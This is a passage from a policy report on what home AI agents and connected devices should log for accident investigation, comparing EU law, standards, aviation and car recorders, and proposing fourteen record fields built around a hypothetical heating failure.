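The AI Act's logging duty applies only to systems classified as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially. They must also help the provider (the company that places the system on the market) monitor it after sale, and the deployer (the organisation that uses it) monitor its operation. The same logs might help an injured person find out what happened, although that is not one of their required purposes.

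Article 12 sets minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as cameras that pick out wanted people in a crowd. The logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result. Providers of other systems have to work out for themselves which events to record.

Two further articles, both reproduced in a record-keeping guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), set how long logs must be kept. Providers and deployers must each keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months is far longer than Home Assistant's ten days, but an injured person has three years to bring a product liability claim, so a company that applied only the minimum could lawfully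 delete the evidence long before a claim arrived.

The duty also covers only logs under the company's control. A landlord who uses a vendor's cloud service may control none of them. The model company is normally neither the provider nor the deployer of the finished system, so these two articles don't oblige it to keep anything. Article 25 partly fills this gap by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers what information and technical access they will give it. Amendments adopted in July 2026 made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. A careful provider could use the agreement to demand logs from the model company, but the Act does not require this.

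The same amendments, in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for products covered by the laws in Annex I.

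Many systems will be exempt for longer, because the rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. A system counts as already on the market if the first unit of its type and model was on the market before that date. A company that sells one unit in November 2027 can then keep selling identical ones for years without adding logs. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption is more useful for a device that never changes than for a cloud agent, whose vendor may redesign it several times a year.

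### Which ambient systems count as high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or the product it belongs to. The uses in Annex III include safety components in road traffic and, as Addleshaw Goddard notes, in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Software that prevents dangerous pressure in a district heating network would probably qualify, but a radiator valve in one flat probably would not, because it controls how a customer uses heat the network has already supplied.

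Whether the AI Act treats a camera or lock as high-risk depends largely on whether its software identifies people. A lobby camera that compares every visitor with a watchlist is high-risk, but Annex III excludes a lock that only checks whether the person at the door is the resident they claim to be. The gun-detection software at Kenwood High School looked for objects and doesn't clearly fit any entry in Annex III. If a European school used it, the AI Act might not require a log of an alert that brought armed police.

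Under the product route, the AI must be a safety component of a product covered by a law in Annex I, or be such a product itself, and that law must require an outside body to assess the product. A system that stops a lift when its doors are obstructed could meet both conditions, and so could one that shuts off the burner in a gas boiler.

Most household automation fails at least one of them. Under the 2026 amendments, AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, automation or performance optimisation is not a safety component. Vendors will like this wording because they sell automatic heating as a way to save energy. However, the European Parliament and Council added that a system is a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. The tenant's lawyer would rely on that sentence, because heating that shuts off at −6 °C can kill an elderly person.

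The lawyer would then check the second condition. The hub and valve communicate by radio, and the EU's radio equipment law is in Annex I, but manufacturers can usually assess such products themselves. Under the amendments, an outside assessment also doesn't count if a product needs it solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. The heating agent could therefore be a safety component and still not be high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) give practical examples for borderline products, but the Commission published them for feedback and may change them.

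The amendments removed machinery, which includes industrial robots and powered gates, from the part of Annex I where the AI Act's requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements, including those on logs, into the EU's Machinery Regulation so that they apply by 2 August 2028. That regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, already has a logging rule. If a machine's safety functions rely on software that changes its own behaviour, the machine must be able to record data about its safety decisions, and the data must remain available for one year so that authorities can check that the machine complies. Domestic heating controls generally fall outside the regulation.

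### The two standards behind Article 12

Article 12 leaves the technical detail to standards. These are voluntary, but a company that follows a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The first one for the AI Act, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning a company's procedures for developing and maintaining its AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and the Official Journal cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. Two other standards cover logging, and both were still drafts when Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) described them in June.

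The first, ISO/IEC 24970, is an international standard for how an AI system should log events. The version sampled on CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) page uses risk as the main test for choosing which events to record. A typical entry has a timestamp, the component that produced it, a code for the type of event, the data and a severity level. According to the *EU AI Act* (2025) page from VDE, the German electrical engineering association, logging starts in response to normal operation, automated monitoring or human intervention. The logs must include error details and what the system did next, such as retrying, falling back to another method or notifying the user.

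Several of its documentation rules would have helped in the cold flat. The provider must explain and justify its criteria for logging, the accuracy of its timestamps and what happens when the log's memory fills up. A hub vendor following these rules might have noticed that the hub's clock could run 40 seconds fast. An expert could at least have compared the measured error with the accuracy the vendor had promised.

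The draft is weaker on connecting records. It requires related events to be traceable to each other only if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. Its example data structure is optional, so an investigator may still have to match entries by hand.

The second standard, EN 18229-1, turns the duties in Article 12 into requirements for AI providers and refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for the underlying techniques. Smith describes the work as deliberately divided, with the international standard setting out the technical specification and the European standard fitting it to EU law. An annex to the European standard links its clauses to the Act, and the presumption of compliance depends on those links.

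For ambient systems, the most useful part of CEN's draft standard *prEN 18229-1* is a note to a definition, under which an event includes an expected change that does not occur. If a sensor should have reported by 22:13:50 and did not, the missing report would therefore be an event. The draft's other examples include changes in temperature readings, devices switching on or off, and changes in data streams from connected devices. The draft doesn't require every system to log all of these, but it makes it harder for a provider to argue that it had nothing to record when a sensor failed to report.

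The draft also improves on the six-month minimum. If the harm from a foreseeable hazard is irreversible, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. This would help when the cause of an injury comes to light a year later. But the draft defines traceability by what a regulator or the provider needs in order to check that the system worked within its intended purpose. A log could meet that definition and still lack the information an injured person needs. If the vendor intended its agent to treat a silent sensor as a sign of no motion, the log might show only that the agent did so.

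By June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and EN 18229-1 had gone out for comment. According to its catalogue, CEN plans to publish EN 18229-1 on 30 May 2027 and the European edition of the international standard two weeks later. The first logging duties apply about six months after that, and the presumption of conformity takes effect only once the Official Journal cites the standards. Companies can't safely wait, because Article 12 will bind them whether or not the standards are ready.

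### What a security log leaves out

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers far more household products than the AI Act. It applies to most hardware and software that connects to a device or network, and to any cloud service that the product needs to work and the manufacturer is responsible for. Manufacturers have had to report exploited weaknesses since September 2026, and the Act's main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. One of these is that products record and monitor relevant internal activity, including access to data, services or functions and changes to them. The manufacturer decides how to apply this after assessing the product's security risks. The Act sets no period for keeping the records.

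Users must also be able to opt out of the recording, which protects their privacy. But the user who opts out may not be the person who later needs the log. In a rented flat, the landlord may hold the account and could switch off the recording without telling the tenant.

Even with the recording on, a security log may not show why the valve closed. Its purpose is to reveal intruders, and the command at 22:14 came from the vendor's own cloud with valid credentials. A typical entry might show that an authorised service had changed the valve's setting. It would not need to show the three signals, the classification or the rule about silent sensors, because none of these involved unauthorised access. Some products might not record the command at all. The log could still help rule out an intruder.

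The best-known technical baselines for consumer devices have the same focus. The European standard ETSI EN 303 645 does not require a log. It advises companies that already collect telemetry, such as usage and measurement data, to check it for security anomalies, and requires them to tell consumers what they collect and why. The parts of the standard that Britain made compulsory in 2024 cover only passwords, reporting weaknesses and the length of support for updates.

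The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) goes a little further in its 2022 consumer baseline, NIST IR 8425. Under the baseline, a product should securely record information about the state of its components that could help detect a security incident. A dead sensor might show up in such a record because an attacker could have disabled it. The baseline also treats the device, its app and its cloud service as one product, which suits an ambient system well. But it is voluntary, sets no retention period and doesn't include recording the reasons behind an automated decision.

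### Aircraft flight recorders

Plane crash investigators have relied on compulsory recorders for decades. A large airliner carries a flight data recorder and a cockpit voice recorder. Under US rules, the data recorder must run from the start of the take-off roll to the end of the landing roll and keep the last 25 hours of data. Airliners built since August 2002 must record 88 kinds of data, and the rules set the range, accuracy and sampling rate for each. The memory sits in a case designed to survive an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a fire at 1,100 °C.

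The list grew because earlier recorders left out important data, such as the position of the rudder and of the pedals that control it. Two Boeing 737s without this data crashed in the United States after rolling suddenly, one near Colorado Springs in 1991 and one near Pittsburgh in 1994. Investigators had to infer the positions from the aircraft's movements, and took more than four years to publish their conclusion on the Pittsburgh crash, which was that a jammed valve had most likely sent the rudder the opposite way to the pilot's command. In 1997 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) extended the list, and newer airliners separately record the positions of the controls and of the surfaces they move. A heating log that contains only the command to the valve likewise doesn't show what the valve did.

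A device that records in a loop can erase the evidence of an accident before anyone saves it. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 over Oregon. The aircraft landed safely, but its voice recorder kept only two hours of audio, and nobody stopped it before it recorded over the whole emergency. Later that year, Congress ordered a move to 25-hour voice recorders. A home hub that deletes its old history has the same problem, though it takes longer to erase the evidence and fewer people know to stop it.

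### Event data recorders in cars

An event data recorder saves a few seconds of data around a crash. The US rule, 49 CFR Part 563, applies to cars and light trucks built since September 2012. It doesn't require a recorder, but if the manufacturer fits one, the rule specifies what it must do. (The EU has required one in every new car since July 2024.)

The recorder must save 15 data elements when an airbag fires or the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. These include the car's speed, the accelerator position, whether the driver was braking, whether the driver's seat belt was fastened, how sharply the crash changed the car's speed, and when the airbags fired. Once an airbag fires, the recorder locks the file so that later events can't overwrite it. The data must still be readable ten days after a standard crash test. Manufacturers must also ensure that a tool for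 reading it is commercially available, so an investigator does not need the company's help.

For years the rule required only five seconds of data from before the crash, with two readings a second. The recording often missed the start of the driver's reaction. In December 2024 the US road safety regulator extended the period to 20 seconds, raised the rate to ten readings a second, and gave most manufacturers until September 2027 to comply.

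The recorder may also save nothing when a car hits a pedestrian, because the impact may barely slow the car. The rule doesn't require it to record the date or location of a crash, or what a driver-assistance system detected. In *Benavides*, a compliant recorder could have shown the car's speed and the driver's use of the pedals, but the evidence that Autopilot had detected a pedestrian came from Tesla's own collision snapshot, which Part 563 did not require. The rule didn't cover the 2002 Ford in *Coates* because the car was ten years too old.

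Under a 2015 federal law, the data belongs to the vehicle's owner or lessee. Other people generally need the owner's consent or a court order. If the same rule applied to the valve, a tenant would have to ask the landlord, who owns it, for the data.

### Recording who was in control

When software can drive the car, investigators first need to know whether the software or the person was driving. UN Regulation 157 requires a separate recorder for this purpose in cars with systems that keep them in their lane and at a safe distance without the driver's constant attention. The recorder makes an entry when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or has a severe failure. Each entry gives the event, the reason where relevant, and the date and time to within a second. The records must also identify the software version.

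The recorder doesn't store video or a history of what the sensors detected. It could show that the car signalled the driver to take over four seconds before a crash, but not whether the signal should have come sooner. The entries are small, so the recorder can keep far more of them than a crash recorder can. A note to the regulation mentions 2,500 entries, or about six months of use. National law determines who may read the entries. The data must survive standard crash tests and remain readable through a standard interface, even if the car loses main power.

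China has made a similar recorder compulsory under GB 44497-2024, a national standard that has applied to newly approved models with automated driving since 1 January 2026. The recorder combines the two approaches by logging changes of control and, around a collision, saving more detailed data about the car's motion, its surroundings, the automated system and the driver. An investigator can then find out who was driving and some of the information the system had. For an embedded agent, the detailed data matters more, because usually nobody else could have been in control.

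### What made the recorders work

All these recorders have a defined trigger for saving data, so saving it doesn't depend on someone noticing an accident. They record a fixed set of data, so nobody has to guess afterwards what a manufacturer thought relevant. The memory survives the event, and investigators have a standard way to read it. The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act are much looser on all four points. Some robotics researchers have proposed an "ethical black box" for robots, copied directly from these recorders.

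An ambient system is harder to equip with a recorder. A crash is sudden and easy to detect, but the tenant's flat cooled over ten hours, with no sudden event to trigger a crash recorder. Continuous recording avoids that problem, as it does in aircraft, but it would also record the tenant's daily life. The threats to the data are different in a flat, too. The hardware was undamaged after the night, and the main threats to the data were the next software update and the vendor's deletion schedule.

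A car or aircraft also has a single manufacturer that is responsible for the whole machine and can connect everything in it to a recorder. In the flat, the sensor maker, hub vendor, model company and valve maker would each have to contribute to a combined record, and no current rule makes any of them responsible for it.

| Regime | Trigger | Content | Retention | Holder | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
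| EU AI Act | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | No fixed list, except for remote biometric identification | At least six months | Provider and deployer, if they control the logs | High-risk AI, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 and EN 18229-1 (drafts) | Operation, automated monitoring, human intervention | Depends on risk, includes times, sources and errors | Longer if the harm is irreversible | Depends on the system's design | AI providers, voluntary |
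| EU Machinery Regulation | Safety decisions by software that changes its own behaviour | Data on those decisions | One year | Not specified, but authorities can request it | Machinery, from January 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Security-relevant activity | Access to and changes in data, services and functions | No set period | Not specified | Most connected products, from December 2027, with a user opt-out |
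| ETSI EN 303 645 | None | Advises checking any telemetry already collected | No set period | Not specified | Consumer devices, mostly voluntary |
| NIST IR 8425 | Changes that could reveal a security incident | State of the product's components | No set period | Not specified | Consumer products, voluntary |
| US flight data recorder | Runs throughout the flight | 88 kinds of data on newer airliners | Last 25 hours | Airline, then investigators after an accident | Airliners |
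| US event data recorder | Airbag or sudden change in speed | 15 required elements | Locked if an airbag fires | Vehicle's owner or lessee | Light vehicles that have a recorder |
| UN Regulation 157 | Change of control, takeover request, emergency, collision | Event, reason, date, time, software version | About six months suggested | Stored in the car, access under national law | Cars with approved automated lane keeping |
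| China's GB 44497-2024 | Change of control, collision | Events, plus motion, surroundings and driver | Set number of events | Stored in the car | New automated models since January 2026 |

### Which rules would have applied to the cold flat

Probably none of these rules required anyone to record why the agent closed the valve. The agent is unlikely to count as high-risk. Even if a court decided that it did, because of the danger to health, the high-risk rules would still not apply to the vendor because of the dates. The equipment reached the market in 2027, and the cold night was in January 2028. The rules for Annex I products start in August 2028, seven months after the harm. The Annex III rules started on 2 December 2027, but they would not cover a system that was already on the market and had not changed significantly since.

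The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to requiring a log. It covers individual products that reach the market from 11 December 2027, so whether it applies would depend on when the manufacturer or importer first supplied this hub and valve. If the devices left the factory for a European wholesaler in the summer, the Act would not require them to log anything. The voluntary baselines would matter only if the vendor had promised to follow them, or if an expert cited them as evidence of what a careful company does.

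If the landlord had instead installed newly made equipment in late 2028 and the same thing had happened in January 2029, the hub and valve would have had to record security-relevant activity, unless the account holder had opted out. The tenant's lawyer could then probably show that no intruder had sent the command. The vendor would still have had no clear duty to record the three signals or that one came from a dead sensor, so the lack of such a record would not by itself give the tenant a presumption of defect.

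## Specify what an embedded agent must record

Since no law in force clearly obliges the hub vendor to record what its agent knew, someone has to work out what such a duty should contain. The best place to start is with the questions an investigator has to answer after a harm:

- What acted?
- On what information?
- Under whose authority?
- With what effect?
- Who could have stopped it?

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) points out that a tamper-evident log may prove that nobody altered an entry but still not show the fact that matters in law. For example, an unaltered entry reading "valve closed, 22:14" answers only part of the fourth question and none of the other four.

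### What Ezell and colleagues would have developers keep

The framework used to form hypotheses about the agent's errors also lists the evidence needed to test them. Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to store, by default, the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, such as filters and the code that reads the model's answer. Each entry would have a timestamp, a component identifier, and anonymised user and session identifiers. In the flat, separate records for each component would show whether the motion signal was already wrong when it reached the model.

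They also want a change log for every new model version and a detailed record of each tool the agent uses. That record covers what the agent tried to do, what information it got back, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after use. Their example of a tool's state is the contents of an online shopping cart. For the heating agent, whose tool is a radiator valve, the equivalent would be the valve's position and arguably the room temperature.

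Ezell and colleagues suggest a default retention period that developers extend when an investigation needs it, and a longer one for riskier uses, such as agents that help with financial decisions. As an example, they cite Anthropic, which in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policy. Approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could also arrange for the companies to store nothing. If the hub vendor had such an agreement with its model company, only the vendor would have a copy of the agent's input. Even with a 30-day period, a lawyer who wrote to the model company in April about a night in January would be too late.

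All this is a published proposal that relies on companies adopting it voluntarily. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that storage costs, privacy rules and uncertainty about liability discourage companies from doing so.

### The ethical black box

*The case for an ethical black box* (2017), by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, proposes that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which would continuously record sensor data and the machine's internal status. UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* adds that the law should require one.

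Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, tried the idea on a fictional accident similar to the cold flat. An elderly woman called Rose falls in her kitchen, and her care robot fails to raise the alarm. Its recorder shows that over the previous 24 hours the robot kept losing its connection to the home's hub, which relayed signals from sensors around the flat. The robot's own sensors were also producing errors, almost certainly because a cleaner had been wiping them with disinfectant. The robot had asked aloud for help with the connection, but Rose probably didn't understand the problem. The investigators conclude that the robot didn't cause the fall, and recommend that it report connection faults to a maintenance engineer instead of the resident. They could not have explained why the robot failed to raise the alarm from a record of its movements alone.

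*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard. The standard has separate fields for the position a motor was told to take and the position it reached, so a recorder in the valve would show whether the valve closed when told to. It also records the time on both the robot's clock and the recorder's, battery level, Wi-Fi status, a code for each decision with an optional reason, and contact details for a responsible person. Data travels only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't interfere with the robot. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest.

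The draft has gaps. Almost every field for operational data is optional, so a robot could comply while recording little more than the time. The draft has no field for noting that a reading failed to arrive, and nothing links the robot's entries to those of another company's device. One sample record is dated 20 April 2022 but gives 1 May as the date of its latest entry, which an investigator would have to treat as a clock fault.

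The researchers tested the recorder by staging accidents with volunteers, as part of the British project RoboTIPS (2025). In July 2022, two investigators correctly worked out what part a care robot had played in an accident by inspecting the scene, questioning witnesses and reading the data logs. In June 2023, investigators found out why a girl's robot dog had started to misbehave, in a scenario that included a software virus.

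*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a February 2024 test that simulated an accident in a warehouse. A worker wearing a powered frame on his arms gets into a scuffle with a colleague, who falls, and later a box falls on the worker. The recorder was meant to save 12 values every second, but an unplanned fault lost the data from the muscle sensors, and the researchers learned more from the test as a result. The investigators saw no sign in the remaining data that the worker had pushed his colleague, but they couldn't be confident without the muscle data.

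In the record of the second accident, every value had dropped to zero, and the investigators correctly concluded that the frame had lost power. Winfield, Webb and colleagues first call this evidence "clear and unambiguous", but later admit that the zeros could also mean that the recorder had failed. They recommend adding a "heartbeat", a regular entry showing that the robot is on and working. An ambient system needs a heartbeat from each sensor so that investigators can tell a still room from a dead battery.

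These tests show that experienced people can use such data, but not how much it helps, because the published accounts don't describe a comparison with investigators who had no recorder. The tests also weren't independent, since Carl Macrae, who led the 2024 investigation, had co-written the 2020 framework. The investigators found the muscle-sensor and control data hard to interpret without an expert, and warned that logs can be persuasive even when they record only part of what happened.

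### Fourteen fields

The list below combines these proposals with lessons from the heating case and Kenwood. No existing law requires any ambient system to record everything on it. "Proposal" marks a field that a published source already recommends in some form, and "inference" marks one drawn from the two cases.

| Question | Field | What to record | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| What acted? | Event identifier | One identifier that every company copies, and the identifier of the event that led to this one | Proposal |
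| | Identity | Serial number of the device, the agent instance and the company running it | Proposal |
| | Versions | Firmware, other software, model and system prompt | Proposal |
| | Updates | What changed, when, and who changed it | Proposal |
| | Clock status | Device time, reference time and last correction | Proposal for the two times, inference for the correction |
| On what information? | Inputs | Each value the agent received and where it came from | Proposal |
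| | Age and gaps | Time of each real reading, any missing reading, and any value that software filled in | Inference |
| | Output | The model's complete answer, before other software changes it | Proposal |
| Under whose authority? | Instructions in force | Prompts, rules and settings, and who wrote each one | Proposal for the text, inference for the writer |
| | Approval | The person who approved the action, or the rule that let the agent act alone | Proposal for the person, inference for the rule |
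| With what effect? | Command | The exact command, its recipient, the time and any reply | Proposal |
| | Physical result | The actuator's measured position and the effect on the room | Proposal for the position, inference for the room |
| Who could have stopped it? | Alerts | Who received each alert or cancellation, when, and whether they opened it | Inference |
| | Overrides | Every attempt to stop or reverse the action, and whether it worked | Proposal for the attempt, inference for the result |

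The event identifier is the most useful field for connecting one company's records to another's. A sample log entry in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has one identifier for the whole workflow and another for the task that called the current task, so a reader can follow a chain of agents back to the start. Companies that share an identifier can keep their own records instead of pooling them, and an investigator can match the records later.

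*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) opens each record with the versions of the agent, model and prompt, the event that triggered the work, and the person or rule that delegated the authority. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) reports that a standard from OWASP, a software security foundation, requires logs of security-critical actions to include the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome. Nobody approves each movement of a radiator valve, so in the flat the approver field should name the rule that allowed the agent to act alone and the company that set that rule.

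The fields on gaps and alerts are the most important additions. In the flat, the gap field would show that "motion: none" followed ten minutes without a reading. At Kenwood, a record of who had opened the cancellation, and when, would have tested the principal's account, though it would not show whether the principal had read or understood the message.

According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the part of an audit log that takes the most resources to record and search at scale is the links between data and the actions it led to. An agent that browses hundreds of documents could generate many of these links, but the heating agent should generate far fewer because it has only three main inputs and one valve.

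### Levels set by the possible harm

Recording all fourteen fields for a lamp would be wasteful. Engineers already use graded requirements. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes IEEE P7001, a standard that sets measurable levels of transparency for five groups of stakeholders. A buyer can use the standard to specify a level before anyone builds the system.

*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), by the EU's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, proposed a duty of "logging by design" for some products. Producers would have to build in recording if an investigator would usually need the data to tell whether one of the product's known dangers had come about. Recording would also have to be proportionate, given its cost, the size of the risk, the other ways of getting the information and the effect on other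 people's rights. By this test, a self-driving car would need a log, but an AI-equipped doll wouldn't, because the doll's log would have to include children's conversations.

The group may have rejected a recorder for the doll too quickly. It argued that better security is the way to deal with hackers, but security sometimes fails, and in the RoboTIPS test the recorder helped investigators explain a robot dog's strange behaviour. Leaving intrusive data out of a log is often better than keeping no log. A log of the doll's software changes and outside connections, with no audio, could reveal tampering without recording the child.

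The levels in the next table are an inference from these precedents and not a published proposal.

| Level | Worst harm to expect | Examples | What to record | Keep for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Annoyance or a small cost | Lamp, blind, speaker | Identity, versions, command and result | 30 days |
| 2 | Injury that develops over hours, mainly to vulnerable people | Heating, ventilation, adjustable bed | All fourteen fields | One year |
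| 3 | Immediate injury, being trapped, or an armed response | Powered gate, door lock, gas burner, weapon alert | All fourteen fields, and raw sensor data around a trigger | Three years |

A weapon alert belongs in the third level, even though it moves nothing by itself, because armed officers may act on it. One year would cover a full heating season and a long stay in hospital, and it matches the period in the EU's Machinery Regulation. Three years matches the basic time limit for a product liability claim in the EU and Britain. At every level, once an injury is reported, the company should keep the records from the relevant period until the claim is over.

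The level should depend on what the actuator can do to a person, not on how advanced the AI is, because a crude program can close a valve just as well as a language model can. The valve maker can't know whether its product will be installed in a garage or an old person's bedroom, so it should assume the most dangerous ordinary use. Keeping three years of records of anyone's comings and goings is also dangerous, which is a reason to keep the third level small.

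### Continuous and triggered recording

A triggered recorder, like the one in a car, uses little memory, but the designer has to predict what the important event will look like. *Data Authorisation and Validation in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) adds that a car's recorder may overwrite an earlier event when it runs out of space, and that these recorders lack data investigators typically need, including firmware and communications.

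A continuous recorder doesn't depend on a prediction. Its main cost is storage, which depends almost entirely on whether it saves text or pictures.

| Record | Calculation | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events from sensors, hub and valve | 2,000 × 500 bytes | 1 MB | 365 MB |
| Complete input and output of the model | 240 calls × 8 kB | 1.9 MB | 0.7 GB |
| One camera image every 10 seconds | 8,640 × 307 kB | 2.65 GB | 0.97 TB |
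| Video at 1 Mbit/s | 125 kB × 86,400 seconds | 10.8 GB | 3.9 TB |

An event size of 500 bytes is realistic, since the ProvThings recorder averaged about 530. At 240 calls a day, there is one every six minutes, and 8 kB holds roughly 1,300 words of English, including the prompt. The image size and interval come from examples in the ethical black box draft. The first two rows add up to 2.9 MB a day, so ten years of text records for one flat would take up slightly less space than one day of video.

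A vendor with 50,000 flats would collect about 146 GB of text records a day. At two US cents per gigabyte a month, a typical price for cloud storage in recent years, storing a year of records for one flat would cost about two cents a month. If the agent also wrote 20 kB of reasoning at each call, each flat would produce another 4.8 MB a day, and storage would cost nearly six cents a month.

The sensible design is therefore to record text continuously and save bulky data only around a trigger. Useful triggers in a home include a sensor that misses an expected report, a device that doesn't confirm a command, a person who overrides the system, and a room that becomes dangerously hot or cold. In the flat, the missed sensor report would have triggered a save at 22:13:50. The low temperature would have triggered another later in the night, but vendors whose software detects a dangerously cold room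 should also program it to open the valve.

The rule should state the minimum memory in days, not in number of entries, because a faulty device that reports the same error every second could otherwise push the useful history out of its memory. The records don't all need to leave the building. BSI's *AI system logging*, an early standards proposal from the British standards body, reports that European Commission observers thought live transmission might not always be necessary, and that a "blackbox" read when needed could be enough.

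### The entries that would have settled the heating case

The tenant's investigator has a hub log and a cloud log, but the agent's input is missing. With the fields above, that night's records would include the following entries.

| Time | Written by | Entry | What it would settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 22:03:50 | Hub | Last motion reading, with the sensor's battery level | Whether a weak battery could explain the silence |
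| 22:13:50 | Hub | Sensor marked as silent, hub clock 40 seconds fast | The order of events, without a dispute about clocks |
| Just before 22:14:05 | Vendor's cloud | The agent's complete input, with the time of each real reading and any value that software filled in | Whether the vendor's code or the model turned silence into an empty room |
| The same moment | Model company | Model version, and its own copy of the input and output | Whether the vendor's copy is complete |
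| 22:14:05 | Vendor's cloud | Command to close, event identifier, and the rule that allowed it | Which company authorised the action |
| Seconds later | Valve | Measured position: closed | Whether the valve obeyed |
| Every 15 minutes until 08:00 | Valve | Temperature at the radiator | When the flat became dangerous, and whether the boiler had failed as well |
| All night | Vendor's cloud | Alerts sent and opened, or a note that no alert existed | Whether anyone had a chance to intervene |

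The third entry would settle much of the dispute between the hub vendor and the model company. It would read either "motion: none, value filled in by hub software" or "no motion data since 22:03:50". In the second case, the entry for instructions in force would show whether the model had followed the vendor's prompt.

Together, these entries would take up less than 40 kB, about the size of a small photograph. They would not prove that the cold caused the tenant's hypothermia, or that the vendor knew about the danger beforehand.

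### Who should have the duty

The duty could fall on the maker of the actuator, the company that issues the command, or the brand on the box.

The valve is present whichever hub controls it, and it can record its own position. Recording a temperature every 15 minutes, at 20 bytes per reading, takes about 700 kB a year, which fits on a very cheap memory chip. But the valve receives only a command, so its maker can't record the reasons for that command.

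The hub vendor issues the command and has the inputs, instructions and output, but it would be recording its own conduct. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares an operator's log to a logbook kept by the crew, in contrast to a flight recorder, which someone else builds and seals. The valve's memory could serve as the second, independent record that Zhao recommends, if the vendor couldn't change it.

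A tenant can most easily find the company whose brand is on the box. But a shop that puts its name on another company's hub may never see any of the data, and the flat contains more than one box.

Published proposals differ on who should do the work of record-keeping. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that agent developers build the logging and that deployers configure and protect it. Whoever runs the software that coordinates several agents, called the orchestration layer, would keep the records coherent across companies. In the flat, the hub vendor would do most of these jobs, because a landlord who bought a finished product cannot configure its logs.

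The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies would place the logging duty on producers. If an operator had to compensate someone because its equipment couldn't log, the operator could recover the money from the producer. For strict liability, the group distinguishes the person who decides to use a technology, such as the landlord, from the company that keeps defining its features and supporting it, such as the hub vendor. It would hold liable whichever of the two has more control over the risk. The same test would be a good way to assign the recording duty.

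By inference, the company that issues the command should have the main recording duty, because no one else can record the information behind it. The actuator maker should have to record only the commands its device receives and their physical results. The brand should have to tell an injured person which companies hold the records. If an agent controls the home through another company's hub, as Google's new service allows, the hub company should record the command and accept it only if it carries an event identifier. The agent's operator should keep the agent's input and output under the same identifier.

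### Cost and trade secrets

Small firms could reasonably object that storage costs little compared with the rest of the work. They would also have to design, secure and test the log and answer requests for it, which would burden a start-up with four engineers more than Google. BSI's page suggests publishing the standard in a machine-readable format with an open-source software library, so that small companies don't each have to write their own. The levels also help, since the maker of a smart lamp would have to record very little. A sensor maker's product would only have to send a regular heartbeat and its battery level.

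Companies also pay when they have to find records later. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes *Cahoo*, a lawsuit over a Michigan agency's automated system for detecting benefit fraud. The state's technology department estimated that producing the evidence could cost more than $1 million, and the agency put the legal review of contractors' emails alone at $1.5 million. The court didn't accept either figure as a reason to withhold the records, and the parties argued for months about file formats. An agreed format would at least have shortened that argument, but these sums overstate the possible saving because lawyers would still have had to read the emails even with a good log.

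The objection about trade secrets is weaker, because the vendor can record its prompts without publishing them. It can keep them on its own servers until a court orders disclosure and decides who may see them. The objection is harder to answer when the model's complete input contains confidential instructions from both the vendor and the model company. In that case, each can store its own text under the shared identifier, and a court's expert can combine them.

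### Companies that would rather not have a record

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) concludes that durable logs and reliable version records would improve nearly every kind of AI investigation, but that adoption is the harder problem. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that companies with no duty to document dangers tend to suppress documents about them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites evidence from cyber insurance that companies bury investigation findings to avoid creating proof of negligence.

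*Acting with AI* (2026) treats adequate logging as part of reasonable agent design, so a missing log could itself suggest negligence. But it notes that the company most likely to be liable also controls the main evidence. A voluntary code therefore seems unlikely to work. *AI Debris* (2026), which proposes a procedure for retiring failed AI systems, admits that nobody can expect organisations to volunteer evidence against themselves, but suggests they will provide it if they would otherwise lose a contract or licence.

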